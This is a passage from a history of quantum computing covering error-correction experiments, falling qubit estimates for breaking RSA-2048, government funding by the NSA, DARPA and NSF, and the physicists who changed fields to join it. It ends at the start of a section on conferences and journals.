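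Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the same university as Aharonov and Ben-Or, has disputed the theorem's condition on correlations since the mid-2000s. He argues that noise in highly entangled systems will tend to affect many qubits at once, and that no device will reach error rates low enough for codes to work. He has not found a mistake in the proof, but his argument is a conjecture about nature that experiments can test. Theorists, including Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, have proved versions of the theorem for some long-range correlation, provided it weakens fast enough with distance.

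Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, objects that no continuous quantity in a real device ever has exactly the value a proof assigns to it. He also objects that 1,000 qubits have about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, far too many to control. Haroche and Raimond had used the same number. The reply is that the machine has to control only its gates, each of which acts on a few qubits, and not each amplitude. A full description of a thousand coins also needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities, but a person can still toss them one at a time. The threshold theorem allows every gate to be slightly wrong.

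*Difficulties in the Implementation of Quantum Computers* quotes a further objection, that extra qubits make a system larger and therefore more vulnerable to decoherence, and that published codes rely on spare qubits free of it. The claim about spare qubits is wrong for fault-tolerant schemes, which treat those qubits as faulty too. The claim about size is true when the hardware is below a certain quality, and a larger code then performs worse than a smaller one. For nearly thirty years after Shor's first code, no quantum processor had clearly shown a larger code performing better.

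### Experiments below the threshold

Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) showed in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* that a larger code could protect information better. They used a superconducting chip and the surface code, which descends from Kitaev's topological codes. Its qubits sit on a grid, and each check involves at most four neighbours. The code's size is measured by its distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the encoded value undetected. A distance-3 code can correct one error, a distance-5 code can correct two, and a distance-7 code can correct three.

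Each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest version used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks. On average, the logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. In a test of the distance-5 code on a second chip, an ordinary computer interpreted the checks as they arrived, for up to a million cycles.

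Two years later the trapped-ion company Quantinuum went much further with Helios, a 98-qubit machine. In September 2026, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Reed and Hayes, 2026) reported 46 errors per million cycles for each logical qubit. In October, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported about 5 per million. *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, a copy of the company's press release in Thailand Business News, says this is a hundredth of the best published rate for any other kind of hardware.

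The October experiment used colour codes, the smallest of which is the seven-qubit code that Shor and Steane had found three decades before.

| Code distance | Qubits, including those for checks | Logical errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each step cuts the error rate by a factor of about 12. The last figure is rough, because it is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each. The size of this factor strongly affects how large a useful machine must be. If a computation needs an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle, and the factors stay the same in larger codes, one logical qubit would take about 5,200 physical qubits at Google's 2024 factor of about 2, and about 430 at Quantinuum's factor of about 12.

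Each cycle takes milliseconds with the ions, compared with about a microsecond on Google's chip. Lavasani and colleagues also tested only memory and Clifford gates, and interpreted the checks after the experiment. At distance 5, the logical two-qubit Clifford operations had an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, but Helios has too few qubits to run the same test at distance 7.

These results contradict the claim that larger codes must do worse, but they are less conclusive about Kalai's correlated noise. To look for rare events, Google ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time, for 20 billion cycles. On earlier chips, high-energy impacts had caused a burst of errors about every ten seconds, which kept the error rate from falling below about one in a million. The new chip did not have these bursts, which Google attributes to a change in the design of its superconducting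 junctions. But about once an hour it had a different kind of burst, in which roughly 30 neighbouring qubits went wrong together, and the team did not know why. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion, which is too high for the largest computations.

So damaging correlations do exist, but the ones Google found came from particular causes, at least one of which engineers could remove, and they didn't grow worse with entanglement as Kalai predicts. Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlation between errors more than one cycle apart. But their distance-7 test lasted only 580,000 cycles in total, so it would probably have missed anything as rare as Google's hourly bursts.

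Researchers now also use the codes to study the hardware. On Helios, certain checks failed too often at certain points in a run, which led the team to a fault in the software that tracked the qubits' phases. Barium ions can leak out of their two working energy levels into six others, where they spoil every gate they take part in. The team added laser pulses to push them back, which cut the logical error rate by a factor of 4 at distance 3 and 8 at distance 5, compared with a circuit that dealt with leakage only by swapping qubits.

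### Fewer qubits for RSA-2048

Because of better codes and algorithms, the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to factor a 2,048-bit number has fallen much faster than actual machines have grown. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would need 20 million physical qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to less than a million under the same hardware assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025).

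| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubits × days | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Grid with links between neighbours, 0.1% gate errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 million | The same |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | Movable atoms, 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
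| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips, 1-microsecond cycle |

Much of Gidney's reduction in qubits came from arithmetic. The 2019 design used a little over three logical qubits for every bit of the number. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to compute the powers approximately with little more than half a logical qubit per bit, but it needed two trillion Toffoli gates instead of three billion. Gidney cut the gate count by a factor of more than 100. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly and found a more efficient way to make magic states. The resulting machine is smaller but runs for longer, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time hardly changed.

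Another way to save qubits is to use codes that protect many logical qubits per block, where the surface code protects one, though the hardware must be able to link distant qubits. Bravyi, Cross and Yoder (2023), in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*, described a code that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, where the surface code would need nearly 3,000. Its threshold, 0.8%, is about as high as the surface code's. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, proposed using even denser codes with atoms that laser beams can move. Their largest code would hold 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms. Versions of their machine with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms could also factor the number, but far more slowly than the version in the table.

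The October estimate is lower mainly because it assumes a different qubit, the cat qubit, which stores 0 and 1 as two opposite oscillations in a superconducting circuit. Adding energy to the oscillations makes bit flips exponentially rarer but increases phase flips only linearly. A designer who can ignore bit flips needs to correct only phase flips, which a code like Shor's three-qubit one can do without the full nine-qubit construction.

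But factoring a 2,048-bit number requires cat qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* acknowledges that even two months would be much longer than anything measured so far. If the qubits lasted only an hour between bit flips, the machine would need about 45,000 of them. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company developing cat qubits.

The drop from 20 million qubits to under a million is the most reliable part of the trend, because those estimates assumed the same hardware. The later estimates depend on capabilities that nobody has yet combined in one device. Cain and colleagues say the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in a single array, but have not yet computed with them.

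## Who paid, and why

Bennett and Brassard had no budget for their cryptography prototype in 1989, which was typical of the field. Ten years later a committee of nine leading researchers, including Bennett, Preskill, Vazirani and Wineland, wrote in the National Science Foundation's *Quantum Information Science* that the field's most spectacular advances had come mostly from individual "zealots" who had no dedicated support and were sometimes actively discouraged. By then the US military and intelligence agencies had been funding research for several years.

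The most interested of these agencies was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications and intercepts those of other countries. Shor's algorithm mattered for both jobs, because a country with a quantum computer could use it to read other countries' secrets. Officials usually give the defensive reason. In *National Security Drives Quantum Computer Research*, Seffers reports that the NSA's Barry Barker said the agency had to know how likely such a machine was in order to protect military and intelligence computers. MeriTalk reports a similar argument from Gil Herrera, the NSA's director of research, who said that policymakers need to know when to change their ciphers. The best public evidence of the offensive reason comes from documents released by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. PBS NewsHour's *NSA aims to build quantum computer that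 could crack world's encryptions* (2014) reports that they showed the agency investing nearly $80 million in "a cryptologically useful" quantum computer.

Barker said that most people guessed a quantum computer was "many decades away", and that this really was a guess. The NSA didn't need to think one was likely to justify funding the research, because governments take years to replace their ciphers and paying university physicists was a cheap way to find out how much time they had. Companies had less reason to pay. Seffers reports that researchers expected quantum computers to have fewer uses than ordinary ones and to make less money.

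### The military and intelligence programmes

People from the intelligence agencies attended the NIST workshop in August 1994. The Army Research Office, which funds university research for the US Army, then sponsored its own workshop on quantum cryptography and quantum computing. In October 1995, 18 months after Shor's discovery, it published a call for proposals (Army Research Office, 1995). Applicants had until 8 December to send a short outline, and those with the best outlines had until 7 March 1996 to send a full proposal.

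Later calls came from several agencies together. The Army Research Office issued *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2001) with the NSA and the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which paid for research on behalf of the intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) took over ARDA's work in 2007. In IARPA's *Quantum Leaps Part 2*, the former programme manager Michael Di Rosa recalls that ARDA's charter, from the mid or late 1990s, included investigating quantum computing.

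IARPA planned its programmes as steps towards a fault-tolerant machine. In 2009 it began paying for better superconducting qubits, and then for small circuits on several kinds of hardware. Its LogiQ programme, which started in about 2016, gave four teams roughly seven years to make an error-corrected logical qubit, and all four succeeded. The next programme asked teams to entangle two logical qubits. IARPA also paid for more specialised machines. Route Fifty (2017) reports a contract worth up to $45 million for a group led by the University of Southern California to build 100-qubit annealers, which are related to Farhi's adiabatic computer.

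The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, had wider interests. According to DARPA (2020), the agency funded studies of electron spin in the 1990s that led to advances in data storage, and later funded more than a dozen quantum programmes. One of them, QuIST, covered quantum computing, communication and algorithms. It cost $100 million over fiscal years 2001 to 2005, according to WordDisk's *QUIST*.

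The Army and NSA programmes benefited from stable staff. Henry Everitt was the Army Research Office's contact for applicants in 1995 and still had the job in 2004. Mark Heiligman of the NSA attended workshops in the field in 1999 and 2002, and by 2004 he was ARDA's contact. The two agencies still work together, and in June 2026 they launched another joint programme (Ligon 2026, *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*).

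### QUIC at Caltech

DARPA was a less dependable funder, as Preskill told Zierler (2021) in *John Preskill*. After Shor's result, DARPA called for proposals in quantum computing. Preskill, the experimental physicist Jeff Kimble and three other principal investigators won a five-year award for a project called Quantum Information and Computation (QUIC).

The DARPA grant helped Kimble carry out his first teleportation experiment and supported Preskill's work on error correction. It also paid Kitaev's salary for a year as a visiting professor at Caltech. Preskill had never been able to do anything like that before, although he had been comfortably funded as a particle theorist by his share of a large Department of Energy grant that was always renewed. DARPA was interested in cryptography, according to Caltech Magazine's *Quantum's Hub*, but Kitaev's best new idea was to compute with anyons.

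After two years a new programme manager took over at DARPA and cut the award. Preskill learned that the same thing had happened to others, and that a multi-year commitment from DARPA might last only as long as the manager who made it stayed in the job. He had also learned that "with money, you can do things". Kimble encouraged him to apply to a civilian agency for more.

### The National Science Foundation and Europe

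The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences, had supported a few related projects for some time. On 28 and 29 October 1999 it brought about 100 scientists and engineers to Arlington, Virginia, to discuss what more it should do. Officials from the NSA, the Army Research Office, DARPA and the European Commission also came.

The nine researchers on the steering committee wrote afterwards that the United States, "via the NSA in particular", led the effort to build a large quantum computer. But they thought it was "far behind" Europe, which had launched a major initiative, in research on the foundations of the subject. They asked the NSF for stable, long-term funding, mostly for individuals and small groups following their own curiosity. They also wanted work on topics "beyond the Shor", such as quantum networks and more precise measurement. Because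 they were asking for money, they had a reason to play up the European lead.

Its most serious complaint was that excellent young scientists were earning doctorates in the field and then leaving because nobody would fund their work for long enough. University departments were also reluctant to hire people whose subject did not fit the usual divisions. Five years after Shor's algorithm, the defence agencies had paid for plenty of research but had not made the field a safe career.

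The NSF responded with QuBIC, a programme for interdisciplinary work. Towards the end of the Clinton administration, the NSF also received a large funding increase for its Information Technology Research programme, which people at the time credited partly to Vice-President Al Gore. Preskill says this programme paid for many practical things and also for "a lunatic fringe of blue sky research", which included his. He and Kimble asked for a centre that would combine theory and experiment. The NSF manager, Mike Foster, wanted only the theory, and from 2000 the NSF paid $1 million a year for a theory institute at Caltech.

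Computer scientists also wanted a programme of their own. *Theory of Quantum Computing and Communication*, the report of a January 2002 workshop, asked the NSF division that funded their subject to set one up. It argued that computer science had already contributed Shor's algorithm and much of error correction.

### What the money was for

The most detailed record of what the defence agencies wanted is the Army Research Office's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2004), another joint call for proposals with ARDA. It offered four kinds of grant.

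| Grant | Work | Expected cost per year | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept maturation | A team builds qubits and gates and designs a logical qubit | $500,000 to $1 million | 4 years |
| Short-term concept | One or two investigators explore a new kind of hardware | Under $300,000 | 1 to 3 years |
| Algorithms | Theory only | Under $200,000 | Up to 3 years |
| Graduate fellowship | A doctoral student joins a funded group | Under $50,000 | 3 years |

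Most of the effort was to go into building a machine. Every proposal had to show how it would advance or extend a "roadmap" for quantum computing that ARDA had drawn up. Large projects faced an inspection in the second year. A team that missed its milestones would receive only its students' costs in the third year, and then its project would end. The agencies also stopped accepting small proposals to answer one open question about an established kind of hardware or make one measurement on it. Researchers could still do such work as part of a large project or apply elsewhere.

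The grant terms required theorists to assume that a perfect quantum computer already existed and to look for problems it could solve faster than the best classical method. This was the same division of labour as in the circuit model. The call suggested ten areas of mathematics as examples, including algebra, number theory and logic, which suited an agency whose interest was in ciphers. It did not mention simulating physics or chemistry, the use that Feynman had proposed.

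The agencies also paid for many students. Herrera says that in nearly 30 years the NSA has funded "hundreds if not thousands of PhD students" in quantum and related fields. That is the agency's own loose estimate, but even hundreds is a lot for a field that had only a small circle of enthusiasts in 1993. The fellowships were cheap, since a single large project could cost as much as 27 of them. Only US citizens could hold one, although the supervisor and even the university could be foreign. Students who changed supervisor or left quantum computing lost the money.

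### Glickman's explanation

Susannah Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, thinks Shor's theorem can't explain all this spending. She wrote quantum algorithms as an undergraduate and wondered why anyone would pay for algorithms for computers that might never exist. Her supervisor pointed out that Charles Babbage had developed a theory of computing long before there were digital computers. This answer did not satisfy her, she told Pugliese (*Susannah Glickman*, 2026), because Babbage had not been anticipating the machines that people eventually built. To find out who was paying for the work, and why, she interviewed early researchers and government officials for a doctorate at Columbia, which she finished in 2023.

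According to Crease, in *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?*, Glickman's answer has two parts. The first is a familiar story about technology and national power, in which each technology has a natural course of development and a country that fails to invest in it will fall behind. Supporters of the US semiconductor industry had used this story against the Soviet Union in the 1970s and Japan in the 1980s. Their best argument was Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and later changed this to every two years. People came to treat this rule of thumb as a law of nature, and the investment it attracted helped make it come true. Glickman argues that advocates of quantum computing presented their machine as the next stage in the same progression.

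The second part is the size of the promises. Advocates said that quantum computers would break most ciphers, work out how proteins fold and find better ways to make fertiliser. Famous physicists such as Feynman and Wheeler lent these promises credibility. Glickman studies what the promises did and takes no position on whether they are true. In EASST's *The History of Technoscientific Promises and the Promises of Technoscientific History*, she writes that some managers in government and industry came to expect quantum computing to repeat the milestones of ordinary computing on much the same timetable.

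Scientists usually give a simpler explanation. Preskill says that Shor's algorithm immediately interested the defence agencies because of its use in cryptology. On this view, they wanted a quantum computer for that purpose, and error-correcting codes then gave them reason to think one could work.

The two explanations overlap, because Glickman counts code-breaking among the promises. Shor's algorithm was also a promise about a future machine, though an unusual one, since any mathematician could check it. The explanations differ on whether the agencies would have paid without the algorithm, and the dates support the scientists' explanation. Moore's law was nearly thirty years old in 1994, and Feynman had proposed his simulator in 1982. If a story about national power and a famous physicist had been enough, the money could have come in the 1980s, but it came within 18 months of Shor's algorithm,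 which showed how to break RSA.

The other half of the scientists' explanation fits the dates less well. The Army Research Office called for proposals more than a year before theorists had the threshold theorem, when most experts still thought that noise would prevent any large quantum computer from working. Error correction may have kept the agencies interested, but it can't have first persuaded them.

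Glickman's account fits the later money better, especially money from agencies that had no ciphers to protect. NSF officials wrote the preface to the report on the 1999 workshop. They listed Shor's algorithm first among the causes of the field's "explosive growth" and the approaching end of Moore's law second, and they left out error-correcting codes. The scientists wrote the summary that follows, and they began with national competitiveness and the shrinking of computer chips. Caltech also mentioned shrinking devices when it announced its NSF grant. The argument about shrinking chips does not follow from Shor's theorem. A quantum computer speeds up only certain problems, so it can't take over from ordinary chips when they stop improving. The scientists were using the story Glickman describes, whether or not it persuaded the NSF.

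The best way to settle the question would be to read what officials wrote to each other between 1994 and 1996. The scientists are largely right if those officials argued about RSA and error rates, and Glickman is right if they argued about Japan and the future of the chip industry. Many of the NSA's papers are still secret. Published histories are a poor substitute because many were written by researchers in the field, who, as Glickman found, care a great deal about how the story is told.

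Historians could also compare quantum computing's funding with that of other proposed successors to the silicon chip. Advocates of those technologies could make the same argument about Moore's law but had no result like Shor's algorithm. If they received similar sums in the same years, the algorithm mattered less than physicists think. Historians could also check whether budgets rose after technical advances or after political changes. The NSF's grant to Caltech came six years after Shor's algorithm, during a general increase in spending on information technology.

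## The researchers who changed fields

When the agencies began funding quantum computing, almost nobody had trained in it. Wineland and Monroe had worked on atomic clocks, and most of the other founders also came from different fields. The table lists eight of them.

| Researcher | Earlier field | Start in quantum computing | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umesh Vazirani | Complexity theory | By 1992 | Professor, Berkeley |
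| Andrew Yao | Complexity theory | By 1993 | Professor, Princeton |
| John Preskill | Particle physics, black holes | 1994 | Professor, Caltech |
| Jeff Kimble | Quantum optics | By 1996 | Professor, Caltech |
| Alexei Kitaev | Condensed matter, quantum chaos | 1994–95 | Junior researcher, Landau Institute, Moscow |
| Edward Farhi | Particle theory, relativity | 1996 | Professor, MIT |
| Michael Freedman | Topology | About 1997 | Professor, UC San Diego |
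| Jeffrey Goldstone | Particle theory | Late 1990s | Professor, MIT |

Seven of the eight researchers were already professors, and the two computer scientists started working on quantum computing before Shor's result. Most of what is known about their reasons comes from interviews recorded at least 25 years later.

### Preskill and the cancelled collider

Preskill started graduate school in 1975, slightly too late to help build the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. His generation hoped to use the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge accelerator in Texas, to find out what lay beyond it. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after the builders had spent about $2 billion and started digging the tunnel. Preskill told Zierler that the cancellation was "a terrible blow" that left him "in a mood to think about different things".

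Preskill had begun to think about black holes while he waited for the collider. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation, and that the radiation carries no trace of what fell in. If so, a black hole destroys information when it evaporates completely. Particle physicists found this disturbing, because in quantum mechanics the final state of an isolated system always determines the earlier one. Preskill taught a course on the problem in 1990 and wrote a paper about it in 1992. He read about quantum information in case it helped, and the no-cloning theorem turned out to be relevant, since information that had both fallen in and escaped would exist in two copies. When Zierler asked whether he had planned his research around the collider, Preskill said he had not thought about it in much depth.

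Preskill had also come across quantum computing before and dismissed it. Bennett spent a sabbatical year at Caltech in the early 1990s and told him about Deutsch's 1985 paper. Preskill told Hassinger in *Black hole physics and new states of quantum matter with John Preskill* that he read it and decided Deutsch was just using "very fancy language" to describe a computer that tosses coins. He now calls that judgement completely wrong. About a month after Shor's discovery, Ekert gave a talk on quantum cryptography at Caltech and mentioned the factoring algorithm. Shor's preprint was circulating by email among a group that did not include Preskill, so he got his copy from Ekert.

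Preskill encountered the same idea twice within a few years, but changed his work only the second time. By then, there was an algorithm that solved a problem people cared about, but the collider had also been cancelled. His case alone can't show how much each of these mattered.

Preskill's own accounts don't settle it either. In CERN's *In-Depth Conversation with John Preskill*, he agreed that one could call it a "Eureka moment", but added that he had not at first intended a long-term change. He told Carroll, a physicist who hosts a podcast, that the shift took a couple of years and he hardly noticed it happening. He also warned Carroll that his story probably contained "a little bit of rational reconstruction", and told Zierler that he might have embellished his memory of Ekert's visit.

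### Kimble and the Quantum Computing Club

Preskill has also said that he would not have left particle physics without Jeff Kimble, according to Caltech (2024). He said this in a tribute after Kimble's death, and people tend to be generous in tributes, but the two men's work together makes the claim believable.

Kimble kept doing experiments in quantum optics. Even empty space contains small random fluctuations of light, and Kimble was among the first to "squeeze" them, which means reducing the noise in one property of the light at the expense of more noise in another. His detector registered a quarter of the noise it would have from empty space. He was also a leader in trapping single atoms between mirrors, where an atom interacts strongly with a single photon. Both techniques were useful for quantum information, because squeezing offered a source of entangled light and the trapped atoms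 offered a way to move a qubit between light and matter.

Preskill told Zierler that before 1994, people in quantum optics felt that other physicists did not respect them. A particle theorist like him could see little point in an experiment whose outcome anyone could calculate with pencil and paper. Quantum computing gave experimenters an answer to this objection, because a large enough set of entangled qubits would do things that nobody could calculate in advance.

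Preskill and Kimble started the Quantum Computing Club and held joint meetings of their research groups. Preskill learned what an optics laboratory could do and began to work on protecting quantum computers from noise. In 1998 Kimble's group used squeezed light to carry out the teleportation that Bennett and his colleagues had proposed five years earlier. Eugene Polzik, a visiting physicist who took part, calls it the first "unconditional" teleportation, meaning that the experimenters didn't have to discard failed attempts afterwards.

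Kimble's reasons are less clear. Preskill thinks Kimble saw how well his equipment suited the new subject, but said Kimble would have to speak for himself. In a 2016 lecture, Kimble said the exciting thing about the field was an "explosion in our ignorance, not our knowledge". He said this twenty years after joining the field, so it may not be what first attracted him.

### Kitaev's version of Shor's algorithm

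Alexei Kitaev had been interested in quantum computing for longer than Preskill. As an undergraduate in Moscow in the 1980s, he read the introduction to Manin's book, where a couple of paragraphs suggested that quantum mechanics might solve hard computational problems. He told Zierler (2022), in *Alexei Kitaev*, that the idea caught his imagination but he "didn't know what to do with it". He said he could start only when there was a theory, in particular the definition of a quantum computer as a circuit. By then he had learned some complexity theory in graduate school and regularly attended a seminar on it in Moscow. He was also working on quantum chaos, without making much progress.

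According to Preskill, Kitaev heard in 1994 that Shor had found a way to factor, could not get the preprint, and had to work out his own method. Preskill points out that it is "a huge advantage to know that it's possible". A researcher who knows a solution exists won't give up after a few failed attempts or spend months trying to prove there is none.

Kitaev's method also finds a period, but by measuring an angle. In the earlier example with N = 21, repeatedly multiplying by 2 takes the remainders round a cycle of six: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, and back to 1. For six special combinations of these remainders, multiplying by 2 only rotates all the amplitudes by the same angle. The angle is a different multiple of one sixth of a turn for each combination, so measuring it reveals the period.

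To measure the angle, the computer puts a control qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1, and multiplies by 2 only if the control is 1. This rotates the control's amplitude for 1 relative to its amplitude for 0, and interference turns the rotation into a change in the odds of measuring 0 or 1. Repeating the measurement gives a rough value for the angle. The computer then repeats the process with two multiplications by 2, then four, then eight, doubling the angle each time, so that small differences become large enough to measure. Once the angle is known precisely, the computer uses continued fractions to find the period, as in Shor's algorithm.

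Nobody can prepare one of the six combinations without already knowing the period, so Kitaev started with the remainder 1, which is an equal combination of all six. The measurement then picks one of their angles at random. If the angle is five sixths of a turn, for example, the period is 6.

The same procedure works whenever a computer can apply a set of reversible moves to an object and the order of the moves doesn't matter. It finds every sequence of moves that returns the object to where it started. Kitaev called this task the Abelian stabilizer problem. His algorithm covers both factoring, which uses one move (multiplication by the chosen base), and the discrete logarithm, which uses two.

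Kitaev may well have found the main idea without seeing Shor's paper, as the story about the missing preprint suggests, but he did not write his own paper in complete isolation. *Quantum measurements and the Abelian Stabilizer Problem*, written in November 1995, cites the published versions of both Shor's and Simon's algorithms and refers readers to Shor for part of the argument.

### Anyons and error correction

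In the same paper, Kitaev called precision the most important problem in the field. He saw two possible solutions, error correction and keeping the gates accurate "by some physical mechanism" outside the formal model. Within two years he found a physical mechanism that was also an error-correcting code.

Kitaev took the idea from condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, in which he had trained. Electrons in a very thin layer can behave collectively when they are cold and in a strong magnetic field. This is the fractional quantum Hall effect, and disturbances in such a layer are anyons. He imagined wrapping the layer around a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. It would then have several states of lowest energy that look identical at every point on the surface. A stray photon or a defect acts at one point, so it would affect all these states in the same way and couldn't turn one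 into another. A qubit stored in these states would therefore be safe from both bit flips and phase flips.

Kitaev did not know at the time that another physicist had already shown that a layer of electrons on a torus has several lowest-energy states. He believes that the protection from errors was a new idea. Nobody can wrap a real layer of electrons round a torus in this way, but he used the analogy to design the toric code, a code for ordinary qubits and the forerunner of the surface code.

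Richard Jozsa had met Kitaev at a conference in Japan, and word of him reached Preskill, who read the 1995 paper and invited Kitaev to Caltech. On the first day, over coffee, Kitaev explained how to compute with anyons. Preskill says he understood within 15 minutes because he had studied anyons while waiting for the collider and was by then working on error correction. He told Zierler that it had never occurred to him that the two were connected.

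Preskill and Kitaev remember the invitation slightly differently. Preskill says the factoring paper impressed him and that he first heard about anyons over that coffee. When Zierler asked what had caught Preskill's attention, Kitaev said it was his own work on anyons. Preskill's version has more detail and explains his surprise, but both men were speaking more than twenty years later.

In Moscow, Kitaev was the only person at the Landau Institute working on quantum computing, and his salary could not support a family. The institute rewarded this work with a prize and a substantial rise for a year, but he still depended on long visits to Israel and France for money. He told Zierler that he had not wanted to emigrate until he saw how poor his prospects were. Caltech's *Alexei Kitaev* lists him as a visitor in 1998–99, a senior research associate in 2001–02 and a professor from 2002. Between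 the first two posts, he spent two years in a temporary job at Microsoft.

### Particle theory, topology and computer science

The Microsoft job came through Michael Freedman, a topologist who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1986. Topologists study properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. According to Kitaev, he and Freedman had thought of using topology for quantum computation at about the same time. When Freedman learned about the anyon paper, he emailed Kitaev. Kitaev had the more concrete scheme and Freedman knew the mathematics, and they wrote several papers together. Freedman left his professorship in San Diego for Microsoft, where he later founded Station Q, a group devoted to quantum computing. Kitaev says this was Freedman's dream, but that the company's researchers at first treated quantum computing as an abstract topic in mathematical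 physics.

Edward Farhi's career resembles Preskill's in outline. He earned his doctorate in particle theory in 1978, worked on theories beyond the Standard Model, and took up quantum computing soon after the collider's cancellation. MIT's *Edward Farhi* gives no motive for the move, so the cancellation may not have been the reason. It records that he had turned to general relativity and had studied whether one could create a new universe in a laboratory or build a time machine. He published on both questions before 1993, so he was already working well away from anything the collider would have tested. He had also worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics, as Deutsch had.

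Farhi brought a physicist's way of thinking to algorithms. In 1996 he and the mathematician Sam Gutmann described a quantum search that runs continuously instead of gate by gate. They went on to design algorithms in which a particle spreads through a network, guided by interference. Jeffrey Goldstone, famous since the early 1960s for a theorem about the particles now called Goldstone bosons, joined them at an age when many physicists retire. MIT's profile gives no reason for his move either. The fourth member of the group was Michael Sipser, a complexity theorist at MIT. The four proposed adiabatic computing in 2000. They were also among the first to prove that there is a problem quantum computers can't speed up, the kind of limit complexity theorists typically study.

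Vazirani and Yao made a smaller change than the others, since both kept asking how many steps a computation takes and changed only the machine. Vazirani said he wanted to measure how far quantum physics departs from any classical model. That didn't require a practical application, which may be why he did not need to wait for Shor's algorithm. Yao's paper on circuits is purely technical and gives little indication of why he took up the subject, but it strongly influenced later researchers. Kitaev cited it in 1995 for the equivalence of circuits and quantum Turing machines, and said that circuits were generally more convenient for finding algorithms.

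### What made it possible to move

The collider's cancellation was neither necessary nor sufficient to bring people into quantum computing. Kimble, Kitaev, Freedman, Vazirani and Yao came to the field for reasons unrelated to it. Thousands of other physicists also lost the collider, and most of them did not take up quantum computing. Kitaev changed fields because his institute was failing and his project had stalled. Preskill, Farhi and Kitaev were all no longer fully absorbed in their existing work when something better came along.

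Different things also attracted them. Preskill was excited that some problems are solvable only because the world is quantum. Kitaev had known and liked that idea for years, and needed a definition he could work with. Freedman arrived with his own idea, and Kimble found a new use for equipment he already had. Shor's algorithm alone would probably not have interested all of them so deeply, but related open problems suited people with very different skills.

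Nearly all of them could use what they already knew, so they kept some of the advantage over younger competitors that researchers usually give up when they change fields. Preskill had to learn about computation almost from scratch, but he had studied anyons for other reasons, and this let him recognise Kitaev's best idea when few others could. The field was also so new that there was little to catch up on. Preskill told Carroll that he needed about a year to learn it, and that teaching a course in 1997 brought him close to the front of the field.

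He could take that year because he had tenure, as he also told Carroll. His group had a steady grant for particle physics, so it did not depend on quick success in a new subject. Theorists also needed no equipment. If Preskill or Farhi had found nothing interesting, either could have gone back to his old work having lost a year or two. Experimenters risked losing much more unless they already had the right lasers in the laboratory, as Kimble and Wineland's group did.

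### Senior names and junior risks

Preskill was a well-known particle physicist when he arrived in the small field, and he told Carroll that he met no resentment. People were pleased, he said, because his interest "sort of validated what they were doing". Daniel Gottesman developed the theory of stabilizer codes as Preskill's student. Kitaev was, in Preskill's words, "underappreciated for sure in 1997", and Preskill brought him to Caltech and later found the money to keep him there. Kimble trained more than 50 doctoral students and postdocs, and Polzik estimates that at least 40 of them became professors or research group leaders.

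Approval within the field did not always count for much outside it. Most of Preskill's colleagues in high-energy physics did not see why he cared about error correction, which they considered engineering. Some said that quantum computing was "just quantum mechanics," which physicists had understood since 1925. Preskill could ignore such remarks, but a young physicist applying for jobs had to persuade people who thought this way. When the NSF began funding his theory institute in 2000, he could hire almost any postdoc he wanted because few other places wanted them.

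Shor makes a related point about the foundations of quantum mechanics, the subject that had attracted Feynman and Deutsch. In 1964 Feynman advised his audience not to keep asking how nature could be like that, and then spent time on the question himself. Shor suggests that Feynman meant the advice for graduate students, not tenured professors, because significant new results there are very hard to find. The same was largely true of quantum computing before 1994. Shor had a permanent job at Bell Labs but still kept his search secret because it was so unlikely to succeed.

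Kitaev is the only one of the eight who took a comparable risk from a junior position, and he was very successful. Interviewers seek out people like him and rarely record the students who tried quantum computing and gave up, or the young scientists who left in the 1990s for lack of money. Preskill recalls that some of his students got excited about quantum computing and some didn't, but that "everybody turned out all right". That is their supervisor's recollection, though the students might agree. We could measure the risk more fairly by tracing everyone who wrote a first paper on quantum computing in the 1990s and counting how many were still in research ten years later.

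## Conferences, preprints, journals and institutes

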